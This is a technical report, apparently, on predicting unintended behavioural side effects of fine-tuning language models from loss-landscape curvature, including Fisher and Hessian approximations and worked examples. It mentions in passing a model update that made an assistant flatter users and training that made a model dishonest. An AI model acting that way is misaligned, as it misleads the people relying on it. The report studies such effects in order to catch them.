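# Forecasting the Side Effects of Targeted Fine-Tuning from Loss-Landscape Curvature

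## What it means to forecast a side effect

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further, usually on a fairly small set of examples, to change how it behaves. Targeted fine-tuning is meant to change a single behavior and leave the rest alone, but it often changes others too. A side effect is a change in a behavior that the developer didn't intend to alter, and forecasting it means predicting it before anyone has observed it in the fine-tuned model.

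A developer might want a chat model to refuse requests for phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords. The developer would collect a few thousand such requests, write a polite refusal for each, and train the model on the pairs. Before paying for the training, the developer would like to know whether the model will still add up a column of figures correctly, whether it will still translate a bank's genuine security notice, which looks a lot like a phishing email, and whether it will become less honest by falsely claiming not to know how phishing works.

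Curvature is one possible basis for forecasting side effects. It describes how fast the slope of a model's error changes as the model's parameters change, and developers can measure it on the original model before fine-tuning. Judging whether it works requires defining some terms and then specifying what a forecast must provide.

### Weights, losses and gradients

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. The symbol θ stands for the list of all these weights.

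A loss measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired response. The loss is zero when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight in θ, which gives how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on a batch of examples and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, scales each step. The update, Δ, is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it.

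Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorts current practice into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the responses, and training makes them more probable token by token. In preference fine-tuning, a rater marks one of two responses as better, and training favors that kind of response, either directly or through a reward model, a second network that learns to score responses as the raters would. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own responses to problems with checkable answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. These differences matter to a forecaster because a supervised dataset exists in full before training starts, whereas in reinforcement learning much of the text that shapes the weights doesn't exist until the model produces it.

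Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets a developer use any of these methods while training far fewer parameters. The developer freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 LoRA trains 131,072 parameters instead of 16.8 million. This restricts the directions in which Δ can point, but it doesn't necessarily make the side effects smaller, and a forecast that works for LoRA may fail for full fine-tuning.

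If a model had only two weights, one could draw its loss as a landscape, with the weights as map coordinates and the loss as height. Each behavior has its own landscape over the same map, computed from a set of examples called its reference data, such as sums with correct answers for arithmetic or sentence pairs for translation. The original model is one point on the map. Refusal training moves it downhill on the refusal landscape, and each step also moves it across the arithmetic landscape, where the loss may rise, fall or stay the same.

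The side effect on arithmetic is the change in loss, L(θ + Δ) − L(θ), where L is the arithmetic loss, θ the original weights, and Δ the change fine-tuning makes to them. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), which proposes a method for fine-tuning without losing safe behavior, defines damage to safety the same way, relative to the original model. Some examples were already hard for the original model, and subtracting L(θ) avoids counting that difficulty as an effect of fine-tuning.

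Loss is only a proxy for behavior. A model's loss can rise without changing any of its answers, and a small change in loss can switch the model's answer when two options were nearly tied. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) corrected the answer that FLAN-T5, an instruction-following model, gave to one exam question about research methods in public relations. Afterwards, the model no longer classified "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" as duplicates, although the two tasks have no obvious connection.

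Training on one behavior can change another because both depend on the same weights. Let g be the gradient of the loss that the developer trains on and h the gradient of the loss for some other behavior. One small step with learning rate η changes the weights by Δ = −ηg, and the other loss changes by about h·Δ, which is −η(h·g). Both losses therefore fall if the two gradients point roughly the same way, while the other behavior gets worse if they point in opposite directions. Jin and Ren derive the same kind of relation for the model's raw output scores, where inner products of gradients determine how much a change on one example affects another.

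If h and g are perpendicular, this first-order effect vanishes. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on math problems can break a model's refusal of harmful requests, even though we would expect the gradients of unrelated tasks to be nearly perpendicular in a space of billions of dimensions. The slope at the starting point evidently leaves something out. Curvature is the natural next thing to examine, since a loss that is flat at the starting point can still rise farther away.

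### How much, which, and in what direction

Asking whether fine-tuning will have side effects combines three questions that can have different answers: how much damage the run does in total, which behaviors change most, and whether each behavior gets stronger or weaker. Suppose the phishing developer's refusal training lowers arithmetic accuracy by eight points and translation by one, and raises honesty by two. The answer to the second question is then a ranking with arithmetic at the top, and the answer to the third is that honesty improves while the other two get worse.

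A method can do well on one of these and be useless on the others. It might correctly predict that a long run with a high learning rate does more total harm than a short run with a low one, but the developer still wouldn't know whether to worry about arithmetic or translation. The total also depends on which behaviors are included and how they are weighted. If gains can cancel losses, a model that has changed a great deal may have a total near zero.

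The direction of a side effect is easy to overlook because words like "damage" and "forgetting" already imply one. Refusal, for example, can go wrong in either direction, since a model may start helping with dangerous requests or start refusing harmless ones. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) treats magnitude and direction as separate forecasting tasks. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged, but the distinction applies to fine-tuning too. It matters particularly for curvature, because the commonly used curvature matrices, taken by themselves, never give a negative forecast and so can't predict an improvement.

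### Forecasting, preventing and explaining

The difficulty of a forecast also depends heavily on what information the forecaster has. A before-training forecast uses only the original model and the training data. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines its task as estimating, from a dataset and an untuned model, the rate of some unwanted behavior to expect after training. An after-training estimate is made when the update exists but nobody has tested the changed model. This is much easier, because the forecaster knows exactly how the weights changed and only has to work out the effects.

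*Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) has "predicting" in its subtitle, but its method looks for side effects in a model that has already changed, so it could not have warned the developer before the run. The method needs no access to the fine-tuning data, which makes it useful to an outside auditor. One of its test cases is the removal of weapons knowledge, which could also impair ordinary biology or chemistry. The standard curvature formula is also limited as a forecasting tool because it contains the update, Δ, which anyone using the formula before training has to guess.

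*TuneAhead* (2026) uses statistics of the dataset and short probe runs to predict, before full training, how well fine-tuning will achieve its intended purpose, rather than its side effects. The paper warns against treating the tool as a safety filter.

Preventing side effects is also different from forecasting them. *Beyond Average Safety* uses one dataset for the behavior to improve and another for the safe behavior to keep. Its training method is designed to lower the loss on the first without letting the second deteriorate unacceptably. If such a method works, it may have protected a broad region of weight space without anyone knowing which behaviors would otherwise have suffered. Its success is therefore only indirect evidence that curvature can forecast side effects, even if the method uses curvature. Conversely, a developer might forecast damage perfectly and have no remedy except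 to cancel the run.

Some work explains side effects after they occur. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), for instance, looks for descriptions of how a fine-tuned model differs from its source in ways that the training data did not explicitly target. Such explanations are useful, but they are a weak test of a predictive theory, because someone who already knows that refusal collapsed can search a very large space of weight directions for one that fits that outcome.

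Several research fields study what this report calls side effects under other names. Researchers in continual learning, who train one model on a series of tasks, call the decline of an earlier ability "forgetting". Safety researchers use "alignment tax" for the loss of general ability caused by safety training. Much of this work aims to prevent or explain these effects, so its results need some reinterpretation before they can support a claim about forecasting.

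### What a good forecast must deliver

A useful forecast ranks behaviors by how much they will change, so the developer knows where to look. In principle, the developer can check the ranking by fine-tuning the model, measuring every behavior before and after, and comparing the predicted order with the actual one. One measure of agreement is rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

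Researchers have to test a forecast on interventions they didn't use to build it. Every forecasting method involves choices, such as which layers and reference examples to use, and a researcher who bases them on the outcomes can make almost any method appear to work. Jin and Ren set a good example by dividing the errors they correct into one group for developing the forecast and another for testing it. They also test with the two groups drawn from different tasks. Ideally, researchers would also repeat the fine-tuning, because *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that some datasets fail to reproduce their side effect when the same model trains on them again. This limits how reliable any forecast made from the data can be.

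A forecast must also beat simple baselines. The obvious one is the size of the update, measured as the length of the vector Δ, since bigger changes probably do more harm. This is a strong baseline for total damage, but it can't rank behaviors because it gives the same number for arithmetic as for honesty. The baseline to beat for the ranking is ordinary fragility. Jin and Ren use a rule of this sort, which predicts that the model will forget an example if earlier updates made it forget that example often enough. The rule ignores what the new training is about, so a forecast that can't improve on it identifies fragile behaviors but adds no information about the particular intervention. Wang and colleagues add baselines that use only the data, including a keyword search and a language model's prediction of what the dataset will do.

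Finally, the forecast must take less computation than training a copy of the model and testing it. Running the updated model on all the old examples would show exactly what it had forgotten, so Jin and Ren's definition of the problem excludes any forecast that repeats such a run for each new update.

### Why anyone would want one, and why they might not

The best argument for forecasting is that tests cover only the behaviors somebody thought to test. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger, then began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations and a small trial with real users had generally looked good, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. This broad update combined several changes, so it is an imperfect example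 of targeted fine-tuning, but the gap in testing is the same.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a more targeted case. Anthropic had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, and found that this training had contributed to dishonesty. It dropped the training from Opus 4.8, which then fell for scammers more easily and made less money in a simulated vending business. Ye and colleagues, who cite the same episode, point out that developers usually catch side effects only after training, and often after release, and that there are too many possible effects to check.

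This argument is somewhat weaker for curvature than it looks, because computing the curvature for honesty requires reference data for honesty, so somebody must already have thought of honesty. But a forecast could require little work per behavior. A developer might measure the curvature for several hundred behaviors once, on the original model, and reuse the measurements for every dataset under consideration. The list of behaviors would still be finite, but it could be far longer than any set of tests that a team would want to run for each dataset.

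The best argument against forecasting is that a trial run may take little compute. Wang and colleagues timed LoRA fine-tuning of two models with 12 and 14 billion weights on a single A100, a data-center chip from 2020. Training took between 28 minutes and about two hours, while their forecasting method took 7 to 12 minutes. At those speeds, fifty trial runs would take roughly 25 to 100 chip-hours, plus testing, so the absolute saving from forecasting is small. A trial also produces the exact update rather than an approximation, and people can talk to the resulting copy and find problems that nobody had thought to test for. Some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, though the company released it anyway.

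Lambert notes that a single experimental run in research on large-scale reinforcement learning can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so even a rough forecast would be very useful there. But the model writes much of its own training text during these runs, so a forecast made before training has the least information to work from.

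## From curvature to predicted damage

Basic calculus gives a formula that uses curvature to approximate the side effect of any update Δ on any behavior whose loss a developer can compute.

### The second-order expansion

Suppose for a moment that the model has only one weight. The loss for some behavior has slope h at the starting point, and the slope grows by H for each unit that the weight moves. After the weight has moved by Δ, the slope is h + HΔ, so the average slope along the way is h + ½HΔ. Multiplying that by the distance gives a rise of hΔ + ½HΔ². With billions of weights, the same reasoning gives the second-order Taylor expansion:

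L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ h·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

Here h is the gradient of the behavior's loss, and H is now a matrix, the Hessian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j increases. The expression ΔᵀHΔ is a single number, the sum of Δᵢ × Hᵢⱼ × Δⱼ over all pairs of weights. The quadratic forecast uses only the second term, ½ΔᵀHΔ, often with another curvature matrix in place of H.

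*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewrites this term as half the squared length of the update times the curvature along its direction. Doubling the length therefore quadruples the predicted damage. Changing the direction can have a much larger effect, because the loss of a large network typically curves steeply in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest.

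### Hessian, Gauss-Newton and Fisher

A language model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and then converts the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. The weights thus affect the loss in two stages, first by changing the logits and then by changing the loss that follows from them. Either stage can contribute curvature, and the chain rule splits the Hessian accordingly:

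H = average of JᵀSJ + average of Σⱼ rⱼKⱼ

J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, and S contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Kⱼ contains the second derivatives of logit j with respect to the weights. The residual rⱼ is the model's probability for token j, minus 1 if j is the correct token. Both averages are over the behavior's reference data.

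The first average is the Gauss-Newton matrix, G. It keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits but treats the logits as linear in the weights. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the gap between H and G by the size of the residuals, so the two matrices coincide when the model gives every correct token a probability of 1. Real text is never that predictable, but the gap also closes if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the next token in every context, because the residuals then average to zero.

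Researchers often prefer G even when they could compute the Hessian H, because G never has negative curvature, while H can in some directions. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, adds that contributions to G from different examples can't cancel each other, which makes G easier to estimate from a small sample.

The Fisher information matrix, F, is computed from the model's probabilities instead of its losses. For each context in the reference data, the forecaster samples a token from the model, takes the gradient of that token's log-probability, and multiplies the gradient by its own transpose. F is the average of the resulting matrices. It is large in directions where a small change in the weights greatly changes the model's probabilities.

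For softmax outputs and the usual log-probability loss, F equals G exactly. *Revisiting Natural Gradient for Deep Networks* (2013) proves this case, and Martens extends it to a broad class of output distributions. The two are equal because S depends on the model's probabilities but not on which token was correct, so sampling tokens from the model gives the same average as using the real ones. JΔ is a straight-line prediction of how the update will change each logit. Because F equals G, the forecast ½ΔᵀFΔ is half the variance of these predicted changes at each position in the text, with each token weighted by its current probability. An update that raised every logit by the same amount would have zero variance and wouldn't change any probability.

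### Curvature as a distance between two models

The Fisher matrix also approximates the KL divergence between the old model and the new one. To compute this divergence, one samples tokens from the old model and averages the amount by which the new model lowers their log-probability. The result is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. Expanding it in Δ therefore gives no constant term, since the models are identical at Δ = 0, and no linear term, since zero is the lowest value it can have. The matrix of second derivatives at that point is F, so

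KL(old, new) ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

with an error that grows as the cube of the update's length. The inputs are the prompts in the behavior's reference data, so each behavior has its own F and its own forecast.

For example, suppose a model's only weight is the log-odds that it refuses a phishing request, and the probability of refusal starts at 0.5. The Fisher information is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Raising the weight by 0.2 increases the probability to 0.55. The forecast is ½ × 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.005, and the exact KL divergence is 0.00499. Lowering the weight by 0.2 reduces the probability to 0.45 and gives the same divergence.

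If refusal is the desired response, the loss falls by 0.095 when the weight goes up and rises by 0.105 when it goes down. The quadratic forecast matches the shift in the probabilities almost exactly, but it is about twenty times smaller than the change in loss and does not show whether the loss will rise or fall.

### When the slope can be ignored

Forecasting loss with ½ΔᵀHΔ requires a reason to leave out the gradient term h·Δ. The usual reason is that the model is already at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Watts and colleagues argue that pretraining runs for so many steps that the gradient of the pretraining loss becomes small, and *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) assumes that pretraining ends near a local minimum.

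This is reasonable for the pretraining loss as a whole but much less so for a single behavior. At the minimum of a total loss, the gradients of its parts add up to zero, but each part can still have a steep gradient. A chat model trained to be both helpful and cautious could easily be at a point where a small step would improve refusal and worsen helpfulness, or the reverse.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* makes the stronger assumption that the original model's probabilities match the reference distribution exactly. The rise in loss then equals the KL divergence for updates of any size, and ½ΔᵀFΔ approximates both. This assumption rules out improvement, because the model already matches the reference perfectly. An appendix offers the weaker condition that the loss must rise by at least the quadratic forecast, up to a cubic error. This still requires a zero gradient, because if the loss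 sloped downward in any direction, a short enough step that way would lower it and violate the condition.

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, a method for editing a model while preserving its other abilities, avoid the assumption by measuring something else. They point out that developers don't usually train large language models to convergence, and that the reference data are only a proxy for the pretraining data anyway. In place of the change in loss they use a Bregman divergence, which is the change in loss minus its straight-line part:

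D = ℓ(new logits) − ℓ(old logits) − (slope of ℓ at the old logits)·(new logits − old logits)

D and its gradient are both zero at Δ = 0 for any weights, so the second-order expansion of D is ½ΔᵀGΔ even if the model has not been trained to convergence.

The definition of D omits the straight-line part, but the actual loss still includes it. For a language model, D is exactly the KL divergence from the old model to the new one. The correct token enters the loss only through a term that is linear in the logits, and the subtraction cancels that term, so D would be the same even if every label in the reference data were wrong. D therefore measures how much the outputs change, not whether they get worse. That suits an editor who wants to leave everything else as it was, but a developer who wants to know whether arithmetic will deteriorate also needs the gradient.

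### Two behaviors and one update

A model with two weights is enough to show both what the formula can do and how it can fail. Suppose that arithmetic has a curvature of 50 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second, while translation has 0.2 along the first and 20 along the second. The off-diagonal entries are zero. Refusal training moves the weights by Δ = (0.02, 0.1). The quadratic forecasts are:

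- arithmetic: ½(50 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.1²) = 0.0105
- translation: ½(0.2 × 0.02² + 20 × 0.1²) = 0.100

The predicted damage is about ten times greater for translation than for arithmetic, even though arithmetic has the sharpest direction, because the update mostly changes the weight to which translation is sensitive. Swapping the two numbers in Δ leaves its length unchanged, but the forecasts become 0.25 for arithmetic and 0.005 for translation. A curvature forecast therefore accounts for the update's direction as well as its length.

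Now suppose translation was not at a minimum and had a gradient of (0, −1.5). The gradient term is −1.5 × 0.1 = −0.15, and adding the curvature term gives −0.05. Translation therefore improves, even though the quadratic term alone ranked it as the most damaged.

A smaller update would not fix this, because the curvature term shrinks with the square of the update's length, while the gradient term shrinks only in proportion to the length. For an update a tenth as long, the gradient term is 15 times as large as the curvature term. The expansion is most accurate for short updates, which are also the ones where dropping the gradient does the most harm. A forecaster has little reason to drop it, since computing h takes one pass over the reference data and much less computation than estimating a curvature matrix.

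### Guessing the update before training

All of this takes Δ as given. A forecaster who works before training can guess it in at least three ways.

The simplest guess for Δ treats the whole run as one large gradient step, Δ = −ηg, where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the original weights. The forecast for another behavior is then −η(h·g) + ½η²gᵀHg. *Model Merging* (2026) shows that this guess is exact after one epoch (one pass through the data) of gradient descent, and that further epochs add an error of order η². In *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025), the first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient, and the gradients of the first five epochs kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 would mean an identical direction. These results are encouraging, but *Model Merging* tested the idea on vision benchmarks. Adam, a common optimizer for language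 models, also rescales the step for each weight separately, so its updates don't point along −g even at the start.

The gradient also changes direction during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* approximates the weight change after time t of idealized, continuous gradient descent as Δ ≈ −tg + ½t²Kg, where g is the initial gradient and K is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. Even if g is perpendicular to every direction that matters for refusal, Kg may not be, in which case the path bends toward one of them.

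A damped Newton step estimates the total weight change from fine-tuning in a single calculation. If the fine-tuning loss were exactly quadratic with Gauss-Newton matrix G, the step to its minimum would be −G⁻¹g. Flat directions make this formula unstable, so in practice one adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction and uses Δ = −(G + λI)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix. For example, if the slope is 1 in two directions with curvatures 50 and 0.1, the undamped step has lengths 0.02 and 10 in those directions. Setting λ to 1 barely changes the first length but reduces the second to 0.91. The predicted change in flat directions therefore depends heavily on the choice of λ.

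Influence functions, which estimate how adding or removing a training example would change a model, use the same formula. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the formula is meaningful even for a model that has not converged, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies it to language models. Both papers compute G from the original training data, so the formula describes training on the new example while limiting changes to the model's outputs on the original data. Ordinary fine-tuning does not limit those changes, so a forecast that used this G would probably underestimate the damage.

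The remaining option is a short pilot run, in which the developer trains for a small fraction of the planned steps, records how the weights moved, and scales the movement up. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) instead completed a full reference run, usually of 40 steps, then went back to various points along it, nudged the weights in each of eight directions, and replayed the remaining steps. They used the results to build a linear model of how a nudge changes each fact's margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and its strongest rival. For new nudges, the predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.974 to 0.998. This worked with plain gradient descent on small batches, but with Adam, the effects stopped scaling with the size of the nudge after about ten steps.

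A developer who bases the forecast on a pilot run already has a partly trained model they can test. Curvature is then useful only for extrapolating to a longer run, or for covering more behaviors than the developer wants to test.

### What a random update would do

A forecast can be high because the behavior is fragile in general or because this particular update points in a bad direction. To separate the two, one can ask what an update of the same length would do on average if its direction were random. With n weights, each squared entry of Δ then averages ‖Δ‖²/n, where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update, and the products of different entries average to zero. Only the diagonal of F survives, so the expected damage is

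‖Δ‖² × Tr(F) / 2n

where Tr(F), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* derives this formula as a model of harmless fine-tuning, then argues that real fine-tuning doesn't follow it. If 100 directions held nearly all of the curvature for refusal in a model with 8 billion weights, a random update would put about one part in 80 million of its squared length into them, so it would almost never damage refusal. But real updates follow the gradient of a particular task, and the sensitive directions shift as the weights change.

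For the two-weight model, the random-direction baseline is 0.130 for arithmetic and 0.053 for translation. Arithmetic is more fragile overall, but the actual update reverses the order. Because ‖Δ‖² and n are the same for every behavior, the baseline ranks behaviors by their traces and gives the same ranking for every fine-tuning dataset. It is the curvature version of the fragility rule that Jin and Ren use, so ½ΔᵀFΔ has to rank behaviors more accurately than this baseline does.

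### The argument in five premises

The case for forecasting side effects from curvature rests on five premises:

1. The forecaster knows the update or can predict it.
2. The estimated matrix is close to the true curvature.
3. The quadratic form holds over the distance that the weights travel.
4. The reference data cover the behavior.
5. A rise in loss means a change in behavior.

If all five hold, the forecast predicts the correct amount of damage for every behavior. A useful ranking requires less, because multiplying every forecast by the same factor doesn't change the order. Errors that differ between behaviors are therefore the main concern.

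An error only in the update's length doesn't affect the ranking, but an error in its direction can reverse the order, as it did when the two entries of Δ changed places. Some work satisfies the first premise by measuring the update after fine-tuning. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* scores the danger to refusal by combining a Fisher matrix with the weight changes of a model that has already been fine-tuned. The paper fairly presents the score as a way to assess risk before deployment, but it can't be used to predict damage before fine-tuning.

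The full curvature matrix is far too large to compute. For a model with 8 billion weights, it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) says that even estimating and storing the full Fisher matrix is infeasible for large language models. Forecasters therefore use approximations such as K-FAC, which represents each layer's curvature as a product of two small matrices, or keep only the diagonal. These approximations can be very inaccurate. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a diagonal Fisher matrix to estimate how much new knowledge they could write into a compressed model, and their estimate was off by a factor of up to 383.

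The empirical Fisher, a common shortcut, introduces systematic errors. It uses the labels in the dataset, whereas the true Fisher uses tokens sampled from the model. Kunstner and colleagues stress that, despite its name, it is not an estimate of the Fisher. Take a question with two possible answers. If the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.99, the Fisher information in the log-odds is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, but the empirical version is 0.01² = 0.0001, which is 99 times too small. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1, the empirical version is nine times too large. The shortcut therefore makes well-learned skills look too robust and poorly learned ones too fragile, which can distort a ranking of skills by predicted damage.

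The third premise fails when the loss stops behaving like a parabola. In the one-weight refusal model, raising the log-odds by 4 instead of 0.2 gives a forecast of 2, while the true KL divergence is 1.33. When Watts and colleagues fine-tuned models of 60 million weights on computer code, the quadratic forecast computed from the actual updates also usually overestimated the loss, and the error grew with the fine-tuning learning rate. An overestimate may be acceptable to someone who wants a safe upper limit on damage, but the ranking of behaviors becomes less reliable if the overestimate is larger for some than for others. The premise also fails, for updates of any size, when the forecaster omits a gradient term that isn't close to zero.

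Su and Zhang's results show that local accuracy doesn't guarantee much about a whole run. Despite those near-perfect correlations, all five of their preregistered predictions of forgetting failed. Making the smallest model they studied forget a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which they had checked their linear model. The linear model contains no curvature matrix, so these results don't refute the quadratic forecast, but a quadratic forecast validated only on small steps could fail in the same way.

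The fourth premise is that the forecaster's measurements represent the behavior of interest. Curvature computed from two-digit sums may be of little use for predicting damage to long division. The phishing developer who measures honesty on trivia questions could accurately forecast honesty on trivia and still miss that the model has begun to deny knowing how phishing works.

Even a perfect forecast of loss doesn't show which facts a model will forget. Su and Zhang count a fact as forgotten when its margin falls below zero. A fact with a margin of 3 therefore survives a fall of 2, while one with a margin of 0.1 is lost after a fall of 0.2, a tenth as large. Curvature alone can't distinguish these cases, so predicting which answers will change also requires the margins, which the forecaster can measure on the original model.

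## Estimating curvature in large models

The second premise of the forecasting argument is that the estimated matrix is close to the true curvature. Nobody can check this directly for a large model. A single 4,096 × 4,096 layer has 16.8 million weights, so its curvature matrix has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. At four bytes each, they would fill 1.1 petabytes, roughly the memory of 14,000 data-center GPUs, not counting the entries that link the layer to the rest of the model.

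### Curvature without the matrix

The forecast ½ΔᵀHΔ is a single number, however, and computing it doesn't require the whole matrix. For any vector v, comparing the gradients at two nearby points gives the product Hv:

Hv ≈ [gradient at (θ + εv) − gradient at (θ − εv)] / 2ε

where ε is a small number. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, compute these Hessian-vector products for models whose weights are spread over many GPUs. Each product takes about as long as two gradient computations. For a model with 32 billion weights, one product over a batch of 80 texts took 22 seconds on eight GPUs.

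*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need gradients of the behavior's loss. It takes the direction in which one dataset would move the weights, then tries longer and longer steps until the loss on another dataset rises. The shorter this critical step, the higher the "relative critical sharpness". The search usually takes five or six forward passes, which run the model without computing gradients. Because the method uses the actual loss, the measure reflects slope as well as curvature.

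They applied this to OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, before training it further on a mixture of math and general web text. When the mixture was mostly math, the sharpness for web text was about ten times that for the other tasks. At about 70% web text, the sharpness curves for the tasks crossed, so no single task limited the step size. When they trained on various mixtures, about 60% web text gave the best compromise between a math benchmark and a general-knowledge benchmark. The forecast, made before training, was successful, but they checked only the mixing ratio, not the ranking of tasks.

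A stored curvature estimate is useful before the full update exists, because the forecaster can reuse it for many candidate datasets or invert it to guess the update with a damped Newton step. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* notes that inverting it with matrix-vector products alone often takes thousands of them. Once the full update exists, a developer no longer needs curvature and can add Δ to the weights and measure the new loss exactly with one forward pass over the reference data.

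The stored estimates differ in size and in what they leave out:

| Estimate | Values for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One full block per layer | 280 trillion | Interactions between layers |
| Diagonal | 16.8 million | All interactions between weights |
| K-FAC | 33.6 million | Interactions between layers, and any tendency for large activations and large gradients to occur together |
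| EK-FAC | 50.3 million | Interactions between layers, and interactions within a layer that don't fit K-FAC's directions |

### The diagonal

Each diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix is the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to one weight. Using only these entries ignores interactions between weights.

Suppose a behavior has a curvature of 1 along each of two weights and off-diagonal entries of 0.99. This happens when the two weights have nearly the same effect on the output, so that raising one and lowering the other changes almost nothing. Two updates of equal length then do very different damage:

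- Δ = (0.1, −0.1): the true damage is ½(0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0198) = 0.0001, and the diagonal forecast is 0.01.
- Δ = (0.1, 0.1): the true damage is ½(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0198) = 0.0199, and the diagonal forecast is again 0.01.

The diagonal forecast is 100 times too high for the first update and about half the true value for the second. The underestimate can be much worse with more weights. If a thousand weights have identical effects and all move by the same amount in the same direction, the true damage is a thousand times the diagonal forecast.

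These errors can also reverse the ranking of behaviors by damage. If a second behavior has a curvature of 0.5 along each weight and no interaction between the weights, either update does damage of 0.005 to it. The diagonal approximation ranks the first behavior as more damaged under both updates, but Δ = (0.1, −0.1) actually damages the first behavior less than the second.

These errors would average out for updates in random directions, but fine-tuning is different because weights with similar effects tend to receive similar gradients and move together.

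### Sampled labels and given labels

The empirical Fisher, which uses the dataset's labels instead of labels sampled from the model, shrinks as the model fits those labels. The gradient for one example is Jᵀr, where r is the residual, so the empirical Fisher averages JᵀrrᵀJ, which falls with the square of the residual. The true Fisher averages JᵀSJ instead. For a squared-error loss, S is constant, and Kunstner and colleagues point out that the empirical Fisher goes to zero while the true Fisher approaches the Hessian. For a softmax choice between two answers, both shrink, but the empirical Fisher shrinks faster. Cutting the probability of the wrong answer from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the true Fisher about ten times smaller and the empirical Fisher a hundred times smaller.

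The choice of formula had a measurable effect on small image classifiers that van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, trained on five tasks in turn. The training method was elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to each weight in proportion to its diagonal Fisher entry. The experiments compared five ways of computing the diagonal, with 30 runs of each. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the final accuracies were:

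| How the diagonal was computed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Exactly, over all labels and examples | 84.9 |
| Exactly, on 500 examples | 84.6 |
| One sampled label per example | 83.8 |
| Given labels (empirical Fisher) | 83.3 |
| Given labels, squaring the total gradient of each batch | 83.4 |
| No penalty | 69.5 |

The exact calculation did best, but its lead over the empirical Fisher was only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference. On handwritten digits, an easier test, all five versions reached about 99%.

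The scale of the estimates matters more for forecasting than for penalizing changes during training. The batch version, which popular software libraries use, needed a penalty orders of magnitude stronger than the exact version did. Tuning the penalty's strength can compensate for this error, but a forecast has no equivalent setting, so the predicted damage will be wrong in scale. The forecast can still rank behaviors correctly by damage, but only if the error is similar for all of them.

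Van de Ven recommends saving computation by using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula. An exact calculation for a language model would need a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary at every position, so sampling labels is more practical. Researchers usually draw one label per input, which *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists as a possible source of error.

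*Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) avoids the calculation by reusing the running average of each weight's squared gradient that the Adam optimizer keeps during training. This average uses the given labels, squares the mean gradient of a batch instead of each example's gradient, and includes gradients from earlier versions of the model. At Adam's default setting, a gradient from 1,000 steps ago counts 37% as much as the newest one. Even so, Adam's average worked about as well as a calculated diagonal in six settings, which included merging models and removing unneeded weights.

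The diagonal calculated in that comparison was that of the empirical Fisher, so the result doesn't show that Adam's average is close to the true Fisher. The average also pools all the training data, so it gives every behavior the same curvature, and a forecaster can't use it to rank behaviors such as arithmetic and honesty.

### Curvature layer by layer

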